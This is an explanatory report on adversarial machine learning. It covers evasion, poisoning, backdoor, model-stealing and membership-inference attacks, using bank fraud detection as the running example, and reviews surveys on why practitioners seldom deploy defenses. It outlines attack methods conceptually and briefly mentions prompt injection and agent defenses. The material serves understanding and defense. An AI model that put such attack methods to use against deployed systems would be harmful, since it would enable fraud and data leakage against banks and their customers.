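# Why machine learning practitioners do not adopt adversarial defenses

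## Adversarial attacks and the defenses against them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning models and of ways to resist them. A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from example data instead of getting them from a programmer. An attacker exploits this by manipulating the inputs, the training data or a series of queries, either to make the model err or to extract the model or its training data. Researchers showed in 2004 that altered emails could get past the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 that neural networks for recognizing images had the same weakness. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 references on the subject between 2021 and July 2024 alone.

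Many of those papers propose defenses, but firms seem to use few of them. Earlier research had found that most organizations protect their models insufficiently, and Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. To follow their explanations and those of others, a reader needs to know what the attacks are and what the defenses do.

### Four attacks on a bank's fraud classifier

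Fraud detection is a good running example because researchers have tried several of the attacks on real bank data. When a customer orders a transfer, the bank receives a few raw facts, such as the amount, the time, the recipient's account number and the internet address of the connection. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes how the bank's software combines these facts with the customer's history. The result is a longer list of numbers, such as how many transfers the customer made in the past day, the average sum over the past month, and whether the recipient is new. The classifier uses this list to label the transfer legitimate or fraudulent. Hand-written rules often run alongside the classifier, and investigators look only at the most suspicious cases.

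Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the usual formal definition, the attacker starts with an input x and looks for an input x′, within a small distance ε of x, that the model classifies differently. For a photograph, the change can be too slight for a person to notice. An attacker who has the model's internals can calculate the change from the gradient of the model's error, which gives the direction to nudge each feature to increase that error. The attacker then nudges all the features at once. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) applies this technique, the fast gradient sign method, to lower the fraud scores of fraudulent card transactions that a simple model had correctly flagged.

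Evading a real bank's fraud detector is harder. The calculation yields an altered list of aggregated numbers, but a thief can submit only a raw transfer, and Carminati and colleagues point out that often no raw transfer would produce the desired list. In their own attack, the attacker trains a stand-in classifier on other transaction data, obtains a month of the victim's payment history, generates candidate transfers, and sends only those that the stand-in does not flag. This works because an input that fools one model often fools a similar one, a property that researchers call transferability. On two datasets of roughly half a million transactions each, between 60% and 100% of the attacks evaded detection, depending on the detector. The customers' transactions were real, but the frauds used to train the detectors were synthetic.

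*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a card fraudster, unlike someone altering a photograph, does not need to make the alteration imperceptible, because people inspect so few transactions. But every probe is an actual purchase, and the fraudster may lose the card if it is refused. A fraudster with a limited stock of stolen cards therefore has to make money while still learning what works, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can experiment first.

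Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A fraudster can poison a bank's classifier even though the bank labels the training data itself, because banks retrain on recent transactions, and a fraud that passes as legitimate can enter the next training set as an example of legitimate behavior. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, built an attack that exploits this retraining. The attacker starts with thefts that escape the detector, waits for the model to be retrained on them, and raises the amounts as the boundary between "legitimate" and "fraud" shifts. In simulations where the attacker had partial or no knowledge of the system, the detectors caught the attack 55% to 91% of the time. It still ran long enough, in some cases a couple of months, to take between €41,995 and €388,342 on average.

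In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), who include an employee of the payments company Worldline, consider poisoning very difficult in this setting. They argue that even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly inject enough transactions to affect a model that trains on a payment system's daily volume. This conflicts less than it seems to with Paladini and colleagues' simulations, in which the attacker wants to shift the model's judgment of only thirty victims. A backdoor is a related and even narrower form of poisoning, in which the model behaves normally except on inputs that carry a trigger chosen by the attacker.

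Model stealing, or model extraction, is copying a model by using its answers to queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that this can take few queries. Suppose an online service hosts a logistic regression, a simple classifier, and returns a confidence value p with each answer. Then p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is the list of d input features and the weights w and constant b are secret. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, so each answer provides a linear equation in the same d + 1 unknowns. An attacker who sends d + 1 random inputs can with high probability solve for w and b.

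Copying a decision tree takes a more sophisticated search, but still a short one. Tramèr and colleagues trained a tree on German credit data in their own account with BigML, a company that hosts models, then copied it with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. BigML's prices at the time ran from ten cents to five dollars per thousand queries, so the copy would have cost less than six dollars. Withholding the confidence values made extraction up to a hundred times more laborious but did not prevent it. A fraudster can use such a copy to test a planned theft repeatedly without alerting the bank. A bank's own detector gives an attacker less information than these services do, since it only accepts or blocks a real payment.

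Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to respond differently, often more confidently, to records they were trained on than to new ones. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) exploited this difference using "shadow" models, which the attacker trains on known data to imitate the target. The attacker collects the shadow models' answers on records inside and outside their training sets, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Against models trained on 10,000 retail purchase records, the method reached a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. The harm depends on the training set. Membership in a bank's general transaction data may reveal little more than where someone banks, but membership in the training data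 of a model for one disease can reveal that a patient has it.

### What the main defenses do

An adversarial defense is a technique designed specifically to resist adversarial attacks. Mink and colleagues distinguish empirical defenses, which work in tests against known attacks, from certified defenses, which have a mathematical guarantee. Most defenses reduce accuracy or require more computing time.

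In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks a model during training and adds the adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool the model, to the training data with their correct labels. Paladini and colleagues adapted the idea to banking. They altered random legitimate transfers to resemble stealthy frauds, selected those that the detector missed, labeled them as fraud and retrained the detector. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the theft entirely and otherwise cut the average sum stolen by 32% to 96%, but it also caused more false alarms. A model that resists evasion is called robust, usually within a stated limit on how far the attacker may alter the input. Researchers measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under attack; clean accuracy is the share without an attack.

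Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely affects the distribution of noisy copies, so if one answer is common enough among them, one can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the result. The guarantee covers only some inputs and only changes below that size. It therefore suits photographs better than payments, where a fraudster need not keep changes small.

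Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one record. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one customer's record, the probability of any set of outcomes changes by at most a factor of e^ε. In practice, developers add calibrated noise during training. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and an attacker can learn almost nothing about whether the customer's record was in the training set, but developers often accept much larger values to preserve accuracy. The definition directly bounds the success of membership inference. It also limits poisoning to a degree, because no single record can change the model much, but it gives no guarantee against model stealing, because it protects the data and not the model.

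Input detection and filtering screen the data that reaches a model without changing the model itself. A detector can examine inputs one at a time or look for traces of an attack across a sequence of queries, which is the approach of *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026). Attackers can respond by hiding their queries among harmless ones or spreading them over several accounts. Developers can also filter training data, for instance by rejecting any sample that lowers the model's accuracy when added. Filters that search for outliers would do little against the poisoning attack on the bank, whose frauds imitate the victim's ordinary payments. Adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defense, have defeated many published detectors.

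Defenses for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, belong to the same family, and Vassilev and colleagues include them in the same taxonomy. Filters that screen prompts and answers are a form of input detection, as are many defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text the model processes. SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing by combining a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of one prompt.

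### Where ordinary security stops

Passwords, firewalls and access control determine who can use a system and what they can do with it. Evasion, model stealing and membership inference can succeed even when all of these work perfectly. For example, a bank customer could open an account in their own name, send transfers of different sizes to a friend and note which ones the bank holds up. The customer would learn something about the classifier's decision boundary through steps the bank had authorized. Shokri and colleagues carried out all their attacks through the query interfaces that Google and Amazon offered to any paying user. In the NIST taxonomy, attacks of this type use "system interfaces readily available for normal use".

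Programmers can usually fix a bug in ordinary code by changing the faulty lines, but they can't fix a classifier's blind spot this way because it comes from everything the classifier learned. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that even routine practices, such as rejecting invalid inputs and issuing security updates, run into serious difficulty with machine learning.

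Many threats to machine learning systems are not specific to machine learning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) classes access-control failures, botnets and theft of computing resources as non-ML threats. Conventional security measures apply to these threats as they do in other software.

Those conventional measures also make some adversarial attacks harder. Poisoning requires influence over the training data, so it becomes harder when an organization restricts who can edit the data, records where each part came from and checks that nobody has changed it. Secrecy about the model offers limited protection. In Carminati and colleagues' experiments, attackers who knew more about the detector did not succeed significantly more often unless they knew everything about it. Query limits slow model stealing, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that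 motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around them. Evtimov and colleagues observed that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, and recommend cutting off anyone who submits several "wrong" inputs. They also favor inputs that are hard to manipulate. The bank's aggregated features are somewhat hard to manipulate because a thief who chooses today's amount still cannot change last month's payments.

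Measures like these are mitigations. A mitigation is anything that lowers the risk, including documentation, incident response plans and human review of doubtful cases. Adversarial defenses are a subset of mitigations.

### What counts as adoption

A firm has adopted a defense when the defense runs in a product. Mink and colleagues framed their study this way, asking why deployed defenses are missing. Being able to explain adversarial training does not count as adoption. Neither does trying an open-source attack library on a copy of the fraud model in a notebook (an interactive tool for testing code) and filing the results, because the deployed classifier stays the same.

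Some measures are harder to classify. If engineers cap queries per minute to keep servers from overloading, the cap is general security, even if it also slows down someone trying to steal the model, but a monitor they install to detect extraction attempts is an adversarial defense. Survey respondents may draw this line differently, which can raise or lower the number of firms that appear to have defenses.

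## How practitioners were studied and how few used defenses

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from five studies published between 2020 and 2023. Three teams interviewed practitioners and two sent them questionnaires. None of the teams inspected the models, so their figures depend on what practitioners said about their own work and on how each team recruited them.

### Who the researchers asked

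The earliest of the five, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), came from Microsoft. The researchers interviewed 28 organizations, speaking at each to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. They asked whether the organization secured its machine learning systems and which attacks on a list would harm it most. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in what the researchers call security-sensitive fields, such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and finance. All had fairly mature machine learning programs, none were startups, and most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. One would expect organizations like these to protect their models better than most.

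*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) examined smaller companies. The researchers had first approached two large multinationals, but both refused after internal risk assessments. They then turned to European startups, which they found through public databases and their own contacts, and interviewed 15 people, some of them colleagues, at firms with fewer than 200 employees. In interviews that averaged 40 minutes, each participant described a machine learning project, drew its pipeline (the chain of steps from collecting data to running the model) and discussed possible threats to it. The interviewers presented specific attacks only after this discussion. Nine of the 14 participants who gave their background had a PhD, and four of the 15 worked in cybersecurity. The researchers date the interviews to April through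 July 2019 but also write that they held them online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so 2020 seems more likely.

Mink and colleagues took the most care not to attract people who were already interested in security. They advertised a paid interview on Upwork, a website for freelancers, without mentioning security or privacy. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, each with at least a year's experience building predictive models, or gathering data for them, at a company. The interviews averaged 80 minutes and began with the participant's education and current project, to see whether security would come up unprompted. The interviewers then asked about security in general and only at the end about adversarial attacks, when they gave everyone the same definition of the term.

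They also asked follow-up questions when someone claimed to know the subject. Some participants, who might have ticked "familiar" on a questionnaire, turned out to have confused adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete so that one learns to produce realistic data.

The first of the two questionnaires, reported in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021), ran online from July to October 2020. The researchers posted the link on social media, including machine learning groups on Reddit and LinkedIn, and offered no payment. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on it, 94 finished. Removing the students left 83 practitioners, most of them in Europe and about two-thirds at companies with more than 200 employees. They marked each of four attacks, eight software libraries and 14 protective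 practices as unfamiliar, familiar, or something they had implemented or used. Each attack and practice came with a short explanation so that respondents could recognize it without knowing its name. The researchers accept that an unpaid survey may have drawn people already interested in the subject.

Grosse and colleagues had the largest sample, with 139 respondents to an anonymous 32-question questionnaire. They didn't pay participants either. They recruited first from their own contacts and then by sending direct messages to members of online communities for machine learning practitioners. One community was for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defenses, so some respondents may well have tried adversarial methods already. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the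 topic or did not find it relevant to their area. Their answers would probably have made the sample look less prepared.

The respondents reported past attacks, their organization's existing measures and how relevant they found each of several attacks. Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it as significantly less relevant than the real attacks, which suggests that most were reading the descriptions. Some still reported high concern about it.

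### How many had defenses

Of the 28 organizations that Kumar and colleagues questioned, 22 said they did not secure their machine learning systems, three said they did, and three, all government bodies, did not give a usable answer. The paper's introduction, however, says that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools. The researchers may have counted the three government bodies as lacking tools, or confused the number of usable answers with the number of noes. The two counts give similar shares, 88% (22 of 25) and 89% (25 of 28).

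A bigger problem is that Kumar and colleagues describe the same 22 organizations in one place as not securing their systems and in another as lacking the right tools and looking for guidance. A company can lack the right tools and still do something to secure its systems, so 22 of 25 may overstate how many did nothing.

Mink and colleagues provide the clearest figure, because they defined the attacks and asked specifically about adversarial defenses. Twenty of their 21 participants had implemented no defense. Nearly half had not known about the attacks, and only one had proactively tested a model for adversarial weaknesses. However, several participants were forecasting sales or finances, one was classifying images for maintenance work, and another was predicting property values. If only a company's own managers see its sales forecast, there may be nobody to defend it against, so a missing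 defense is not always a mistake.

Boenisch and colleagues can say more about which protections people did use. They sorted the 14 practices into three groups according to how well respondents knew and used them. Up to half of the respondents had implemented the practices in the most popular group:

- access control and general system security
- cleaning the data ("data sanitization") and tracking where it came from
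- combining several models
- watching the inputs that a model receives in use

Only a few practitioners had implemented adversarial training, smoothed a model's outputs, or added a delay to slow down anyone querying the model. Very few had used differential privacy or watermarking, which marks a model so its owner can recognize a stolen copy. Use of the eight specialized libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, was also very low.

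Boenisch and colleagues regard the popular practices as classic security or standard machine learning. This is mostly right, but cleaning data and monitoring inputs can also be adversarial defenses, and we can't tell from a ticked box on a questionnaire why someone does them.

In the same survey, between 10% and 20% of respondents chose "implemented" for each of the four attacks listed, but it is unclear what this answer meant. In the text, Boenisch and colleagues take it to mean that respondents had carried out the attack, for instance to test a defense. But according to their chart caption and their description of the questionnaire, the question was whether respondents had implemented measures *against* the attack. If so, up to a fifth had some protection against a given attack, although they may have been thinking of access control. "Implemented" also need not mean used in a product, since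 the respondents included academic researchers and hobbyists.

Bieringer and colleagues reported much wider adoption, but they counted any technique that makes an attack more difficult, and participants had often adopted these techniques for other reasons. Some kind of defense came up in 13 of their 15 interviews, and all 13 participants mentioned ordinary security such as encryption or passwords. A mitigation relevant to adversarial attacks came up in eight interviews. Three participants had a person checking the system's work, but not for defensive purposes. Three used explainable models, which let people see why the model reached its answer, and only one of them did so for protection. Another participant collected the data on which a model seemed unsure and trained a second version on it, simply to get a better model.

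By this standard, the bank from the previous section has a mitigation if its investigators look at the most suspicious transfers, whether or not anyone there has heard of evasion. Mink and colleagues would probably have recorded the same bank as having no defense. So eight out of 15 and one out of 21 are compatible, and it would be wrong to average them.

Grosse and colleagues also counted mitigations in the broad sense, such as documentation and fail-safe plans, from zero to seven per organization, and tested which organizations had more of them. The number was higher where models had been in production longer, where respondents had already seen someone circumvent their systems, and where respondents expected to become a target. Organization size made no significant difference. At least 56 of the 139 respondents worked at organizations that were only starting to develop models or had not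 yet put them into production, and some of these may have had nothing to defend yet. This survey, the largest of the five samples, therefore gives no rate for adversarial defenses.

### What samples like these can show

Interview studies are good at discovering which barriers exist. Bieringer et al. and Mink et al. both kept interviewing until they stopped hearing new themes, which researchers call saturation. Bieringer et al. heard no new topics after the eighth interview and stopped at 15, which is some evidence that they had heard the main themes among people like their participants. A barrier that two people describe in detail is real for those two, and probably for others in the same position.

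The interviews do not show how common each barrier is. Mink and colleagues say they did not set out to measure prevalence, and they warn against generalizing from their sample. Even a random sample of this size would give imprecise estimates. If they had drawn their 21 participants at random from all practitioners, finding one adopter would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 24% for the true adoption rate. Three of the 25 organizations Kumar and colleagues interviewed said they secured their systems, which under the same assumption would give an interval of about 3% to 31%. Counts of the reasons people gave are similarly imprecise, so if five participants mention cost and three mention lack of time, this is no evidence that cost is the more common obstacle.

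None of the samples was random, and the likely errors could make adoption look higher or lower than it is. People who volunteer for an unpaid security survey probably care more about security than their colleagues do, and people in general like to appear responsible, so the questionnaires may overstate adoption. The studies may also understate it, because a practitioner may not know about a defense that another team has added. One of Mink and colleagues' participants said, "We also don't know what other teams are doing." Freelancers might be especially likely to miss such defenses. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by also speaking to the person in charge of security. Some companies, like the two multinationals, refuse to talk to outside researchers, and their defenses could be better or worse than anyone else's.

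Still, these teams recruited in different ways, and all those that asked about adversarial protection found little of it. Kumar and colleagues found this mostly at large, security-conscious organizations, Mink and colleagues among freelancers, and Boenisch and colleagues among people who had chosen to answer a survey on security. It is therefore unlikely that adversarial defenses were common everywhere else. The evidence seems strong enough to say that most practitioners did not use them around 2020 to 2023, but too weak to estimate a percentage.

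### Newer figures, and what they measure

Companies have since adopted a great deal of AI, mostly chatbots and other tools bought from vendors. The surveys have changed accordingly, and recent ones cover many more organizations, but their questions are about AI security in general.

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said that their organization had a process to "assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", up from 37% in the 2025 edition. This included 40% whose organizations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% whose organizations assessed them once. Roughly a third had no process. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the 804 respondents as senior executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector, in 92 countries.

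The near doubling in one year suggests that AI security has reached the attention of management, but it does not measure the use of adversarial defenses. A bank could truthfully answer yes because it asks every chatbot vendor where customer data is stored, even if its own fraud classifier has never had adversarial training. Conversely, a small company might train its one model to resist evasion but have no formal process for reviewing the tools it buys. The respondents also hold very different jobs from the data scientists whom Mink and colleagues interviewed. An executive is likely to know that a review process exists but less likely to know what the reviewers test.

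A British government survey gives a much lower figure. The polling company Ipsos conducted the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office (the interior ministry), aiming for a representative sample of organizations. Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and included new questions about AI. Some 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Of this combined 31%, only 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI, and another two in five planned to introduce some.

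The figure for actual AI users could be higher than 24%, because the group includes businesses that had only considered using AI and so had little reason to have rules for it. Twenty-four percent of 31% is about 7% of all businesses. Even if all of these had already adopted AI, they would make up only about 35% of adopters, far below the Forum's 64%.

The difference probably reflects who answered more than any real disagreement. More than half of the interviews in the British survey were with micro businesses, the smallest category, whereas the Forum's respondents include leaders of employers with more than 100,000 staff. In the British survey, 48% of large businesses had formally reviewed the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of micro businesses. The questions also differ, since one is about checks before deployment and the other is about any practice for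 managing risk.

DSIT and the Home Office also report that 81% of all businesses had up-to-date malware protection, 74% had firewalls and 47% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Practices for managing AI risk are therefore less common among businesses interested in AI than two-factor authentication is among businesses generally. Adversarial defenses are presumably rarer still, since even a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot could count as a practice for managing AI risk. Nobody has yet measured the adoption rate of adversarial defenses, but a similar survey would do so if it asked businesses that run their own models about named defenses.

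Recent academic work doesn't fill the gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals with backgrounds in security, privacy or machine learning. The researchers recruited participants through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for alumni of the researchers' university, so the answers may be considerably older than the paper. They had hypothesized that current industry policies follow good security practice for adversarial threats, but found no evidence for this. The result fits the earlier studies but adds little to them, because the survey had only 12 participants and didn't count how many employers run a defense. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports the expert judgment that security readiness is falling further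 behind AI adoption, which could be true even while the Forum's percentage rises.

The evidence is more direct for AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as editing files or sending messages. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) records which security mechanisms were present in 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026, which avoids the weaknesses of asking people what they do. Three mechanisms were in wide use, and all three rely on the user. Fourteen systems let users write policies for the agent, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 16 let users configure the scope of its actions.

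Wang and colleagues compared this with 59 academic papers. Researchers had studied two categories of defense most: intent anchoring, which ties an agent's actions to what the user originally asked for, and trust labeling, which marks information according to how far the agent should trust it. None of the 21 systems used either. The mechanisms they do use are closer to access control and human review than to adversarial defenses, although they can limit the damage from prompt injection. In 2020, Boenisch and colleagues had found a similar preference for familiar controls over specialized ones among people who mostly worked with older kinds of models. Wang and colleagues are arguing for more research on human oversight, and their count of products doesn't show how many companies use each one. Their finding also covers only intent anchoring and trust labeling, so the same products may use other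 specialized defenses.

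## The explanation that practitioners see security as another field

One explanation is that many practitioners have never heard of adversarial attacks or do not regard them as part of their field. If so, they would not think to weigh the drawbacks of a defense such as adversarial training against the risk of an evasion attack.

The best evidence for this comes from the interviews by Mink and colleagues. Their participants generally understood that data needs protection, but several did not think the same of the model trained on it. One, who forecast finances and detected faulty car parts, said that "the data should not get leaked" and could think of no concern specific to models. Another, who summarized contracts for clients, knew of security problems with data but said, "at model level, this is the first time I'm hearing about these things". An engineer who had handled radar data for a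 defense contractor said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields." At the bank in the earlier example, someone with this view might guard the payment records carefully without asking whether a thief could get around the classifier.

Some participants wanted to learn more once the interviewers had explained the attacks, which suggests they had lacked information more than interest. Others continued to think the subject was outside their expertise and did not want to pursue it.

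Many of the security analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, the standard libraries for building neural networks, to be secure against adversarial attacks. Models built with these libraries lack that protection unless someone adds it. The researchers suggest that the analysts were used to traditional software, where they could assume that a large company had stress-tested its libraries before releasing them.

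### How the knowledge fails to arrive

Machine learning produces more new material than anyone can follow, so the participants in Mink and colleagues' study mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which rarely included adversarial attacks.

Clients and managers often set a project's requirements, and participants doubted that these people knew or cared about adversarial attacks. Only one participant, a data scientist working for a defense intelligence agency, had been assigned a task that explicitly involved such attacks. Even in that job, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to convince outside data providers that the threat was real. The data scientist said a typical reply was "oh yeah, I read a paper on that once".

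The security training that employers required covered passwords, phishing and access to code and data. A few participants had also taken specialized courses, such as CompTIA Security+, a general cybersecurity certificate, often because a client or government agency insisted. No participant had learned about adversarial attacks in any of these courses. In 2023 the researchers knew of no certificate in the subject that a client could require.

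Three participants had come across the topic at university, all in master's programs. Many practitioners never take such a program. Mink and colleagues cite a survey by Kaggle, an online community for data scientists, in which 38% of respondents had only an undergraduate degree. Other participants had learned machine learning from online platforms such as Coursera and Udemy, and none of them had encountered adversarial attacks there.

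Practitioners also often learn from colleagues, who recommend papers and help each other understand them. But only the data scientist in military intelligence had colleagues who specialized in both security and machine learning. Several companies held lunchtime talks or programming competitions to spread ideas between teams, but no participant remembered one that dealt with adversarial attacks or included the security team.

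The remaining sources on adversarial attacks were research papers and chance encounters on podcasts, Reddit, Twitter or Medium. With other topics, participants often read a blog post first and then looked for something more detailed, but nobody reported doing this for adversarial attacks. One participant found that podcasts covered how to break into a model more than the modeling side.

Participants had trouble with research papers. The data scientist in military intelligence guessed that one in ten practitioners could read them. Another participant had to read papers three or four times because the papers skipped the basics, and a third complained that they seldom discussed whether a technique was feasible in practice. An engineer who worked on automated transcription said that reproducing a paper's results "is never straightforward".

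University courses did not fully solve this problem. Two of the three participants who had taken one said it relied heavily on papers, and the third remembered two or three lectures on data privacy. All three could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a defense in concrete terms.

Partial knowledge can also give false reassurance. One participant worked for a contractor that offered its models to clients through an exposed interface. They had heard of adversarial examples and found them worrying, but thought an attacker would first need to get deep into the company's internal systems. But an attacker can construct them from outside, for instance with a stand-in model, as in the attack on the bank. A questionnaire that covered only whether people had heard of adversarial examples would have counted this participant as aware.

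### How aware practitioners were

Boenisch and colleagues tried to measure awareness, starting with 18 items from their questionnaire that covered four attacks and 14 protective practices. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a common trait behind people's answers, and dropped five items that were only weakly related to this trait. They calculated a score from the remaining 13 items and rescaled it so that the least aware respondent scored 0 and the most aware scored 1.

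The median awareness score was 0.39, with a quarter of respondents below about 0.17 and a quarter above 0.52. The researchers concluded that awareness was relatively low, but a relative scale cannot establish this. The median shows only that the middle respondent was 39% of the way from the least aware person in the sample to the most aware, so a group of experts could have produced the same figure.

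A simpler and more convincing result is that 24% of respondents had never heard of any of the four attacks, even though a short explanation appeared beside each name. The attacks were evasion, poisoning, model inversion (querying a model to learn about its training data) and impersonation (imitating someone's data records, for example to gain access as that person). The sample probably leaned toward people interested in security, so the share among all practitioners could well be higher.

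The score is also a rather indirect measure of knowledge about adversarial defenses. The researchers dropped adversarial training and four other items, but kept access control and homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data. The answers ranged from "not familiar" to "have implemented", which mixes knowledge with experience. Someone with long experience of data protection could therefore score well without knowing how to make a model robust.

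Boenisch and colleagues then tested which respondents had higher scores:

| Characteristic | Relation to awareness score |
|---|---|
| Years working with machine learning | Positive (r = 0.36) |
| Developing custom models or tools, not only applying libraries | Higher scores |
| Rating model security as important | None found (r = 0.07) |
| Level of education | None found |
| Company size | None found |
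| Working with personal data | None found |

The correlation with experience is moderate, at 0.36, which means that experience accounts for about 13% of the variation in respondents' ranks. Some of the correlation may reflect the form of the questions, since people with longer careers have had more chances to implement something. The correlation also fits how respondents said they learned about machine learning security. Of the 83, 61 learned through practice and 56 through self-study, but only 25 learned at university.

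The lack of a link with education is weaker evidence than it seems, because 68 of the 83 respondents had a master's degree or doctorate, which left few people to compare them with. Respondents' degree levels also don't indicate whether they studied security. The test of company size divided the same 83 people into nine groups. Its result came close to significance before the researchers corrected for running several tests, and they question how far it generalizes. Larger studies could find that either factor matters.

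### The survey of 12 professionals

If practitioners overlook adversarial attacks because they see security as another field, people trained in security should be more concerned about these attacks than people trained in machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues reported this pattern among 12 professionals. Concern was associated with work experience or education in security, and with education in privacy, but not with a background in machine learning.

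The published data do not support this conclusion. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples. Its p-value is the total probability, assuming no real link, of the observed table of answers and all other tables that are equally or less likely. The researchers appear to have calculated only the probability of the observed table, which is never larger than the p-value. They also miscalculated the result for privacy education, where their formula gives 0.18, not the published 0.001.

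Running the full test on their tables gives p-values of about 0.80 for security experience, 0.07 for security education and 0.73 for privacy education, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. Machine learning education, which was said to make no difference, also has a p-value of 0.07.

Even the direction of the association is doubtful, because participants with security education, if anything, rated security as less relevant to machine learning. Of the seven participants with some security education, one chose "extremely relevant" and six chose "moderately relevant". Three of the five without it chose "extremely relevant". The tables record only these relevance ratings, which are not quite the same as concern about attacks.

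Twelve people are too few for tests like these. Even a gap as large as six out of seven against one out of five would appear by chance about 7% of the time in groups of this size. The researchers also ran several such tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. They acknowledge that the sample is too small to generalize from.

Eight participants had experience with neural networks, and seven of them had worked with convolutional networks, which are commonly used to classify images. Only four of the eight thought convolutional networks had or might have security problems, although researchers had been publishing adversarial examples for image classifiers for about a decade.

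Kakkad and colleagues also asked what adding security to a machine learning project would affect. About two-thirds of participants expected it to affect accuracy most, and about a sixth each named time and overall performance. Participants rated ethics as the most important factor when considering security, followed by convenience, and gave money a lower priority. These answers suggest that professionals who know about the attacks may still hesitate to adopt a defense because it could reduce accuracy. However, the researchers did not ask whether any of these factors had stopped a project from using a defense, and people may be reluctant to rate money above ethics in a survey.

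### Caring and knowing without defending

Practitioners can see security as a separate field and still think it is important. In Boenisch and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents rated the security of their models as important or very important, though the introduction described the survey as being about protecting machine learning systems, which may have encouraged this answer. Respondents who gave higher ratings were not noticeably more aware. The correlation between rating and awareness was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.28 for 83 respondents, so a weak link is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

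In interviews by Kumar and colleagues, all 28 organizations said the security of their AI systems was important to their business, but only five said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One interviewee called attacks on traditional software a "known unknown" and attacks on the organization's own models an "unknown unknown".

Some people who build AI agents express similar concern. Participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) chose ethical principles and ranked risks for their products. An AI engineer, a software developer, a technical specialist in banking and a research scientist all included "Privacy Protection and Security" among their three principles. The risks they ranked included incomplete evaluation and agents sharing confidential information, but not an attacker manipulating the agent. Four people are too few to represent agent developers, and choosing a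 principle from a list reveals little about what someone knows about security.

This evidence makes indifference a poor explanation for practitioners' lack of knowledge, but it doesn't refute the view that they see security as another field. A data scientist can believe security is important and still think of it as a subject for other people to study.

At least 11 of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants had heard of adversarial machine learning, yet only one had implemented a defense. If that person was among the 11, and everyone else had adopted defenses at the same rate of one in 11 once informed, the number of adopters would have risen from one to about two. This is a rough calculation from a tiny sample, but it suggests that most participants would still not have adopted defenses if all of them had known about the attacks.

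The questionnaire by Boenisch and colleagues supports the same conclusion for some defenses. More respondents knew about adversarial training and output smoothing in theory than had implemented them. About half had heard of TensorFlow Privacy, a library for training models with differential privacy, but very few had used it. However, most respondents did not know differential privacy or watermarking as methods at all, so they could not have chosen to use them.

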